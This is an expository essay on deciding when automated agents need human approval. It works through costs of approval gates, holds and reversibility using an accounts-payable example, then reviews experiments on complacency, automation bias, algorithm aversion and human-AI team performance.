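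Suppose the reviewer still catches 60% of errors, but only ones that somebody would have noticed in time anyway. If the department already has a hold, each of those errors would have cost only $20 to cancel. Approval then saves 24 cents per payment and costs $3. The hold and approval together cost $23.14 per payment, compared with $20.38 for the hold alone, so adding approval is now a clear loss, where before it was a clear gain.

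*Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a related problem, in which an automated alarm alerts a person who then examines the evidence. The person and the alarm receive noisy, partly correlated signals. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to best balance detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, but the paper shows that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair. A department should likewise judge an approval gate by the errors that only it catches, so the reviewer needs different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, rather than a second look at the same screen.

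### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Office software raised a version of this problem in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, an assistant that worked inside the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to edit.

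Take the choice between acting and doing nothing first. Let B be what the user gains when the system does something she wants, compared with leaving it undone, and let C be what she loses when it does something she does not want. Acting has the higher expected value when the probability that she wants it exceeds

C / (B + C)

Horvitz expresses the same condition with four utilities, one for each combination of whether the system acts and whether the user wants it to. If an unwanted calendar window is a nuisance of 1 and having to schedule unaided is a nuisance of 3, LookOut should act whenever it is more than 25% sure the user wants help.

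Asking the user usually falls between acting and doing nothing. A needless question annoys her less than a needless action, but it wastes a moment if she did want the action. Adding asking as a third option typically replaces the single threshold with two. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

The threshold for acting is higher when the user is absorbed in something else, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive. It is lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if the system did nothing. Aircraft designers also take account of the harm an interruption can do. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that if an engine catches fire during takeoff, an airliner's sensors may detect it at once, but the fire bell may not ring until the aircraft has climbed to perhaps 400 feet.

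The rule for approval gates is Horvitz's upper threshold expressed in dollars. If the answer to a question is always right, an agent should act without asking only when its chance of being wrong is below c/E, the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. When asking costs $3, that threshold is about 20% for the draft and 0.1% for the payment. An agent that is 98% sure it is right should write the draft without asking, but ask before making the payment. This assumes that the agent is right 98% of the time when it states 98% confidence, which a department can check only by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results.

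LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on each outcome. Horvitz points out that such a setting still implies a view of what the outcomes are worth. The same is true when a finance manager asks to see every payment above a certain amount. If late recovery always costs the whole payment and timely recovery costs a tenth of it, as in the example above, the $3 review is worth its cost only for payments above about $1,700. A manager who sets the limit at $100 is implicitly assuming that the agent makes more mistakes, that the reviewer catches more of them, or that payments are harder to recover.

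When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user continue. Horvitz prefers that a system do less but do it correctly, rather than make a precise guess that someone has to undo. An accounts agent can likewise leave a doubtful payment as a draft, with a note about what it could not confirm.

### The value of waiting

Economists had already studied irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits were uncertain and the development would be permanent. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). A planner can preserve the area this year and develop it next year, but cannot undo the development if the area turns out to have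 been more valuable intact. Even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, preserving the area therefore has an extra value, now usually called option value, which a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

It does depend on learning something in the meantime. Suppose a supplier appears to have changed its bank account, and there is a 10% chance that the request is fraudulent. Paying a genuine supplier today is worth $5,000 to the department because it keeps a delivery on schedule, and paying a fraudster loses $20,000. The choices compare as follows:

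- Paying now is worth 0.9 × $5,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,500 on average.
- Never paying is worth nothing, so paying now looks like the right decision.
- Waiting a day costs $100, but if the clerk phones the supplier and learns the truth, she pays only when the request is genuine. That is worth 0.9 × $5,000 − $100 = $4,400.
- Waiting a day without phoning anyone, and then paying, is worth $2,400.

The delay gains $1,900 if someone uses it to find out about the account and loses $100 if nobody does. This is also why the hold made so little difference in the table when nobody watched the queue.

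Jeff Bezos popularised a simpler version among managers in his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders. He called some decisions one-way doors because they can't be reversed, and said people should make them slowly and after consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, which can be reversed, and individuals or small groups should make them quickly. He mainly warned that large companies become sluggish by applying the slow process to both kinds. For example, an accounts department makes this mistake when it requires a signature on every draft.

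The distinction between one-way and two-way doors is easy to remember, but the example payment fits neither category, because people can usually recover it at some expense and occasionally cannot recover it at all. A reversible decision can also become irreversible with time. A queued payment is easy to cancel on Thursday but may be gone by Friday evening, so anyone who sorts decisions this way has to consider how long each one can be reversed.

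### Four objections

Tying delegation to reversibility suggests letting agents make cheap, reversible changes without approval. The accumulation of small errors alone doesn't undermine this rule, because review costs accumulate too. At the figures above, 10,000 drafts without approval would produce about $2,950 of error costs in a year. Reviewing all 10,000 for approval would cost $30,000 and save about $1,770.

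The objection is much stronger when later work builds on the errors. IT Brew describes an agent at a cleaning company that reads job-completion forms and decides whether each one updates an existing record or starts a new one. A wrong choice could overwrite a good record and distort later payouts. CJ Combs, the consultant who worked on it, added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary buffer and looks for signs of overwriting, so an employee can undo a mistake. Here *u* grows with time, because correcting a record after payday also means correcting people's pay. Someone should check at least a sample of the records before payroll uses them, even if no single record justifies a review.

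The rule deals with one action at a time, but an agent with a faulty template can quickly repeat the same error many times. If it releases 40 payments an hour to wrong accounts and a clerk notices after three hours, she has 120 errors to undo. At $2,000 each, that costs $240,000 even if she recovers every payment, compared with $2,400 if the payments were subject to a hold.

An average error rate does not show this danger. An agent that gets 2% of payments wrong in runs of 500 averages ten errors a run, whether it scatters them over the year or gets one whole run in fifty wrong. A department might easily absorb the scattered errors but be unable to pay its staff after the bad run. It therefore also needs a limit on the total the agent can release before a person next checks, set at what the department can afford to lose or try to recover. Zhu and Cai warn of correlated failure in systems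 of several agents too, which is a reason to enforce the limit in the payment tool rather than rely on a second agent to notice the errors.

Policies that rely on recovery fail most clearly when confidential information is disclosed. Once a competitor has read a supplier's prices, noticing the error does not help, so *u* is about as large as *L* and *E* equals *L* whatever the value of *d*. With the same agent and reviewer, a $3 review pays whenever the leak would cost more than $250. Safin and Balta's case for treating misdirected emails as reversible concerns only *d*, so it does not apply to a leak.

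*L* is also harder to estimate for a leak. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people who delegate to an agent from those who bear the consequences without having delegated. If an agent emails out a list of salaries, the department's own loss may be small, and a department that counts only that loss will give its employees too little protection. The surest safeguard is to narrow the agent's action scope so that it cannot open the salary file.

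Doing nothing can also be irreversible. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied maximum thrust but did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that retracting the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together. His argument benefits from hindsight, and a designer would also have to consider false activations. Still, a pilot can extend a speed brake again, so the automatic retraction would have been far easier to reverse than the crash.

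The same comparison supports letting an accounts agent freeze a suspicious payment without approval, since the payment can still go out later. When a tax payment is due at midnight, overpaying may be easier to undo than paying late, if the tax office gives refunds but does not waive penalties. In that case, it is safer for the agent to hold the payment and then send it unless someone objects than to wait for a signature.

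## Experiments on over-reliance

Approval gates and holds both depend on people staying alert to a system that is usually right. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic reason to doubt that they can. She wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer keeps temperatures and flows steady while an operator looks on. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

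Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but the operators copy down the numbers without taking them in. Plants can use alarms instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to say which of the computer's decisions are wrong.

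Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may be no better at the controls than a beginner. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel when the alarm sounds, and handling a failure usually takes more skill than running the plant normally. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

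An accounts clerk could end up in the same position. If an agent has matched every invoice for a year, the first time she has to match them herself may be the day a payment run goes wrong.

This argument predicts that people will miss the failures of a system they are supposed to watch, and that they will cope worse with a failure when the system had been doing more of the work. Both predictions are easy to test in a laboratory. The loss of skill over years is much harder to test there, and the evidence on it comes mostly from workplaces.

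### Watching while busy

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automated system. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

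After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either routine.

This changes Bainbridge's account somewhat. People in these sessions missed failures when other work competed for their attention and the automation behaved too steadily to attract it; dullness alone was not enough. Most office workers are in that position, since a clerk who oversees a payment queue also has to answer calls and email. Half an hour is a short time to monitor, though, and people who did nothing else for a whole shift might do much worse.

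Research on driving fits the same account. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that drivers who took up other tasks had less situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next) with either kind of automation than when driving manually. Highly automated cars give drivers more opportunity to do this, because drivers using only adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road.

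Expertise offers some protection against over-reliance. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device missed a conflict, fewer controllers spotted it than when they worked without the device.

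### Missed alerts and wrong instructions

An aid that gives people instructions can lead them into two kinds of error. An *omission error* is failing to act because the aid gave no instruction. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment on both that she also published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a waypoint on the map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could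 make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

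The students with the aid still performed better overall. The totals in Skitka's report make it possible to work out where they gained and where they lost:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid overlooked | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

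The aid prevented about eleven errors per student and caused about six. It therefore did more good than harm unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. An aid that prevents many slips in a clerk's drafts but leads her to make a few bad payments could easily do more harm than good.

Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the errors well. The students underrated it, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests an attitude that training could correct, whereas several different mechanisms can produce the same error. If an agent leaves an invoice off its list of exceptions, the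 clerk may miss the problem simply because nothing drew her attention to it.

### When the system does more

Bainbridge's point about taking over implies that more automation should help while it works and hurt when it stops. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this trade-off in 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and counted automation as greater if it had a higher level within a stage, reached a later stage or covered more stages.

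Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one by level of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1, where more automation always goes with a lower result, to +1, where it always goes with a higher one.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
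| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |

The pattern supports Bainbridge, though less consistently for workload and awareness than for performance. In two of the 12 workload experiments, people found the more automated condition harder. In six of the 11 awareness experiments, awareness did not fall as automation increased. Tau uses only ranks, so it gives the direction of an effect but not its size. Designers therefore cannot use these figures to weigh how much speed is gained against how much is lost after a failure.

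The researchers then looked at the six experiments in which one system only supported analysis and another also helped to choose the action. In these, the trade-off was much sharper, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Their explanation is that choosing an action requires a person to work out what is going on. When the automation fails, someone who has been choosing all along already understands the current situation, while someone who has been receiving recommendations may have to work it out from scratch.

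If the accounts agent only sets the order, the invoice and the delivery note side by side, the clerk has to work out the amount herself, but if it also proposes the amount, she can accept the figure without studying any of them. The experiments found the greatest loss at the step where the system proposes an answer, even though the proposal looks like a small extra convenience.

Judging by the results listed for each experiment, the −0.90 seems to be based on only two of the six, both from the Berlin laboratory that led the meta-analysis. The mechanism is plausible and the direction of the effect is consistent with the wider set of experiments, but two related experiments cannot establish a boundary for every kind of work.

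Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that experiments of this kind predict much about complex workplaces. They argue that nobody can deduce how complex systems behave from the results of simple tasks, and they would rather base design principles on observations of complex work. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, which gives their doubt some weight. But designers have to choose a level of automation even without perfect evidence, and the meta-analysis is at least a better guide than the old advice that a medium level is best.

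### Complacency or sensible neglect?

In their 2010 review of these experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor automation while doing other things, and automation bias in people who receive advice from a decision aid. A commission error can come from not looking at the contrary evidence or from looking and discounting it, and researchers cannot tell which from the error alone.

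The psychologist Neville Moray objected that people who rarely check a reliable system may be using their time well. Anyone who does not watch a system constantly will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

A small calculation illustrates his point. Suppose a check costs *c*, the agent goes wrong at random *λ* times an hour, and each hour of unnoticed malfunction costs *D*. A clerk who checks every *T* hours will, on average, discover a malfunction about half an interval after it starts. Her total cost per hour is then roughly

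c/T + λ·D·T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / λD)

If a check costs $3, an agent malfunctions once every 100 hours and a malfunction does $600 of damage an hour, its supervisor should check once an hour. If the agent improves until it malfunctions only once in 10,000 hours, she should check once every ten hours. She will then take about five hours to notice a malfunction instead of half an hour. An experimenter who saw only the slower response might call her complacent, even though she is checking at the optimal rate.

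To show complacency, a study has to set a standard for checking before it looks at the errors. It must specify what people need to inspect, how often failures occur, how much other work a check displaces and how much harm a missed failure does. It must also record where people looked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer to this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. They worked out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis and counted how many of those each participant opened. Participants generally opened too few, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Even this standard calls for a full check of every diagnosis, which is too strict if checks take a lot of time from other work and the aid is very reliable.

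Skitka's experiment provides indirect evidence against the charitable reading that people rely on an aid to save attention for more valuable work. If the students with the aid had been saving attention by not watching the gauges, they should have tracked the target better, since tracking was the most demanding task. Their tracking was not significantly better, and they reported as much effort as the students without the aid.

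### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments with professionals have been in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes the results of one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

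| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is alarming even for the most experienced group, but it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so part of it may come from the help that right suggestions gave. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* has the same problem. Clinicians in that study diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. An aid may also err on the cases that people find hardest, and clinicians would do worse on those even without an aid.

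*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids the problem by recording what the experts thought first. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then revised the estimate after seeing an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. It corrected an error in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make the experts yield to the advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse. This last finding is only descriptive because the sample became too small for reliable statistical tests.

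The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments. Those 560 include all the cases in which the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone. To know how often its doctors will follow bad advice, a hospital needs the rate among cases where the advice was bad, which must be higher.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the model's error and their accuracy suffered. That is 0.2% of all assisted observations but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The smaller figure measures the total harm at the model's current error rate, while the larger one better indicates how well pathologists guard against the model's errors.

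Neither figure is close to the drop among Dratsch's radiologists, and averaging them would be a mistake. The tasks and displays differed, and the suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 30% of the later cases, compared with about 2% in the lung trial.

Experiments with language models have so far produced similar results, though they are small or artificial. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based study, found both effects in its title. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave written breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents and found that a higher level of training was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. With so few residents, the true effect could be much weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent prose makes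 wrong advice more persuasive than a bare rating does.

### Attempts to reduce the errors

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs on the same simulated flights. One group received the usual instructions, which said they could verify the aid's directives. A second group was told that they must verify them, and a third was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every directive.

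Only the lesson about errors made a statistically reliable difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those told to verify and 3.84 for those given the usual instructions. The "Verify" label had no effect, and neither did adding a second person, although that person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

Nothing reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that people can check a wrong directive, but an omission gives them no cue to check anything. A department that trains its clerks to question the agent's proposals may therefore still miss invoices on which the agent proposed nothing. To catch those, it needs a separate source, such as suppliers' monthly statements.

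Practice with failures seems to work better than warnings about them. Bahner and colleagues let some trainees experience the aid's rare mistakes during training, and those trainees checked it more thoroughly afterwards. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had included such training, so its figures may underestimate people who have had it. Still, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither experience nor simple instruction reliably removes complacency or automation bias.

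The evidence that accountability reduces over-reliance is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, which is a reason to distrust a reviewer's own account of having checked.

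Explanations have not reliably reduced over-reliance either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation helps only if it lets the reader detect wrong advice. For example, a clerk can check an invoice better by comparing the supplier's old and new bank details than by reading a fluent paragraph about why the invoice is genuine.

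Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this and still abandoned 38 correct judgements, so it doesn't fully prevent over-reliance. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether committing first helped. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some clinicians got the AI system's opinion first and others got it second. Both groups diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources, but that overall gain doesn't show how often either group followed the system's incorrect advice.

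### The limits of short experiments

An experiment lasting an hour or two can detect a lapse of attention but not the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Participants also take only minutes to learn how a system behaves, whereas a clerk may form her habits of using one over months in which nothing goes wrong. Laboratory results could therefore understate over-reliance. On the other hand, mistakes in a simulator don't cause deaths or lose money, so participants may take less care than they would at work.

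Error rates are a more awkward problem. With a model as accurate as the one in the lung trial, a doctor who read 50 cases would meet about one error. To measure how people respond to errors in a single afternoon, experimenters have to plant far more of them, which can overstate how often wrong advice will arise in practice. The extra errors may also make participants suspicious, so that they check more than they would in a clinic. The study can then understate how readily people will follow wrong advice.

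Professionals can also do things in a real consultation that a written case does not allow, such as asking the patient another question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on language models comes from static text cases or structured tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in actual practice that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which did not differ significantly on history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but comparing notes cannot show whether they would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

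## Experiments on under-reliance and on joint performance

People can also reject a system too readily. A clerk who distrusts her agent may stop reading its list of exceptions. In experiments, people have rejected good automation because it raised too many false alarms, they saw it make a mistake, they trusted their own judgement more, or they could not correct its output.

### False alarms and misses

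An alarm can sound when nothing has happened (a false alarm) or stay silent when something has (a miss). Researchers on alarms call acting on an alert *compliance*. They use *reliance* in a narrow sense, for carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, people have reason to ignore its alarm, but they can still take its silence to mean there is no fire.

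Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people are this logical. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the reading left a permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The rest had an alarm that was wrong in 32 trials. Its errors were either all false alarms or all misses, and the researchers told the students which to expect.

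| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure after a genuine alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose alarm missed failures still reacted at once when it sounded, because they knew it never gave false alarms. Students who got false alarms took about four times as long to react to a genuine one, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

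These results fit the theory, but another does not. The alarm that gave false alerts never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials where the alarm was silent and nothing went wrong, evidently because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms thus reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms so easily that they conclude the whole system is faulty, though the extra interruptions may also have distracted the students.

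On average, students with the imperfect alarms did worse than students with none. However, few offices would keep an alarm that was wrong 40% of the time, and the groups had only about eight students each.

The result suggests a drawback to the strict setting in the earlier comparison of lenient and strict settings for software that flags suspicious payments. With 2% of payments wrong, 55% of the lenient setting's flags are genuine, but only 16% of the strict setting's are. The strict setting did better in that comparison, which assumed that staff follow up every flag. It would lose its advantage if staff dismissed about a third of its genuine flags but acted on all of the lenient setting's. The students responded to 93% of genuine alarms when just over half of all alarms were genuine. Staff who see five false flags for every genuine one may well respond to a smaller share of the genuine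 ones, like clinicians who override alerts all day.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

Ordinary, unavoidable errors can also put people off a system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could bet on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In one, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past applicants had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. Before betting, some made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were, some saw the model's results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten predictions.

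People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although its forecasts were more accurate than their own. Betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. The result was the same when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. Seeing a human forecaster's errors did not reliably make people less likely to bet on that forecaster.

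People who see only the model's mistakes have some reason to think less of it. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 state rankings exactly right. It got six, so its actual performance was likely to disappoint them. That does not justify the same reaction among people who saw both sets of results. Across the five studies, 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those people were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance.

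The effect was not always large. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Comparing the agent's mistakes with one's own could be less fair in office work than it was in the laboratory. A clerk sees the agent's mistakes when she corrects them, but she may learn of her own only when a supplier complains.

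### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received a suggestion of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The suggestion was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the man actually weighed 164 pounds. The researchers told some participants that the suggestion came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

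They measured how far each person moved towards the suggestion:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from "an algorithm" and 0.30 for the same advice from people. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds would end up at about 172 with the algorithm's advice and 175 with the human advice. People also gave the algorithm more weight when predicting songs' chart positions (0.37 versus 0.21) and how much one person would like another on a date (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

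These participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, which probably explains much of the difference. People in the Dietvorst studies also tended to choose the model when they had seen no results.

The experiments also gave participants different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues made them choose between the model's forecasts and a person's, so anyone who thought she could add something to the model's forecasts had to reject them outright. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments could adjust their estimates part of the way toward the advice. Logg and colleagues also compared an algorithm with other people, whereas most of the Dietvorst studies compared it with the participant herself, and people tend to discount anyone else's advice. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.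 But self-confidence can't fully explain why people rejected the model, because those who had seen it err also chose a stranger's forecasts over the model's.

People can prefer an algorithm to human advisers and still use it too little. Someone who gives nearly perfect advice a weight of 0.45 keeps more than half of their original error. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experience partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch's study from wrong advice, but it may also lead people to discount correct advice.

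### Letting people adjust the output

If people reject a model because they cannot step in when it looks wrong, giving them a little control might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with a model that predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. They told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then had them choose between their own forecasts and the model's. The terms of this choice differed between groups.

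| What people could do if they chose the model | Chose it in the laboratory (288 people) | Chose it online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 | – | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 | – | 68% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

About as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, even though two percentiles is almost no control over a model that is typically off by 17.5. Those who could move a forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by about five on average.

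The groups that could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more people used the model. The adjustments themselves may not have improved it. Suppose that people's own forecasts are off by 25 percentiles on average and the model's by 17.5. If 32% of a group uses the unaltered model, the group's average error is 22.6. If 76% uses it, the group does better even if adjustments raise the model's error to 21.8. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse.

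An office that could require everyone to use the unaltered model might do even better. Letting people adjust the model helps mainly where they are otherwise free to ignore it.

Giving people too much freedom to change a model's forecasts can cancel the benefit to accuracy. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* includes a study, not among the three main studies in the final version, in which 1,040 people did the airline task. Letting people change half of the forecasts by any amount raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but this group was no more accurate than the group that could change nothing. When people could change each forecast by up to five ranks, 75% chose the model and accuracy seemed to improve slightly, though the improvement fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

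A tight limit may also work better over time. In the final version's third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the model only within limits in the first round performed better in the second than people who could adjust it freely, and were about as satisfied with the process.

Adjustments had little chance to help in these tasks, because the model used the same information that participants received. But a clerk who has just heard that a supplier is going bankrupt may have information that is not in the agent's records, and a tight limit on adjustments would prevent her from acting on it.

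How much control a person needs also depends on the kind of decision. A department could let its clerk move the agent's proposed payment dates by up to three days, which would do little harm and might stop her from redoing the schedule by hand. She needs a full veto over a supplier's bank account, because the account number is either right or wrong. A feeling of control can make people more willing to accept a system's work without making them better at finding its errors. A manager who sees that the clerk changed a few dates should not conclude that she checked the payees.

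### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* distinguishes two standards for how well a person and an AI system work together. The pair achieves *augmentation* when it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* when it does better than whichever partner is better alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 85%, and the two together 80%. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the doctor does better with the system, but the system would make fewer mistakes alone.

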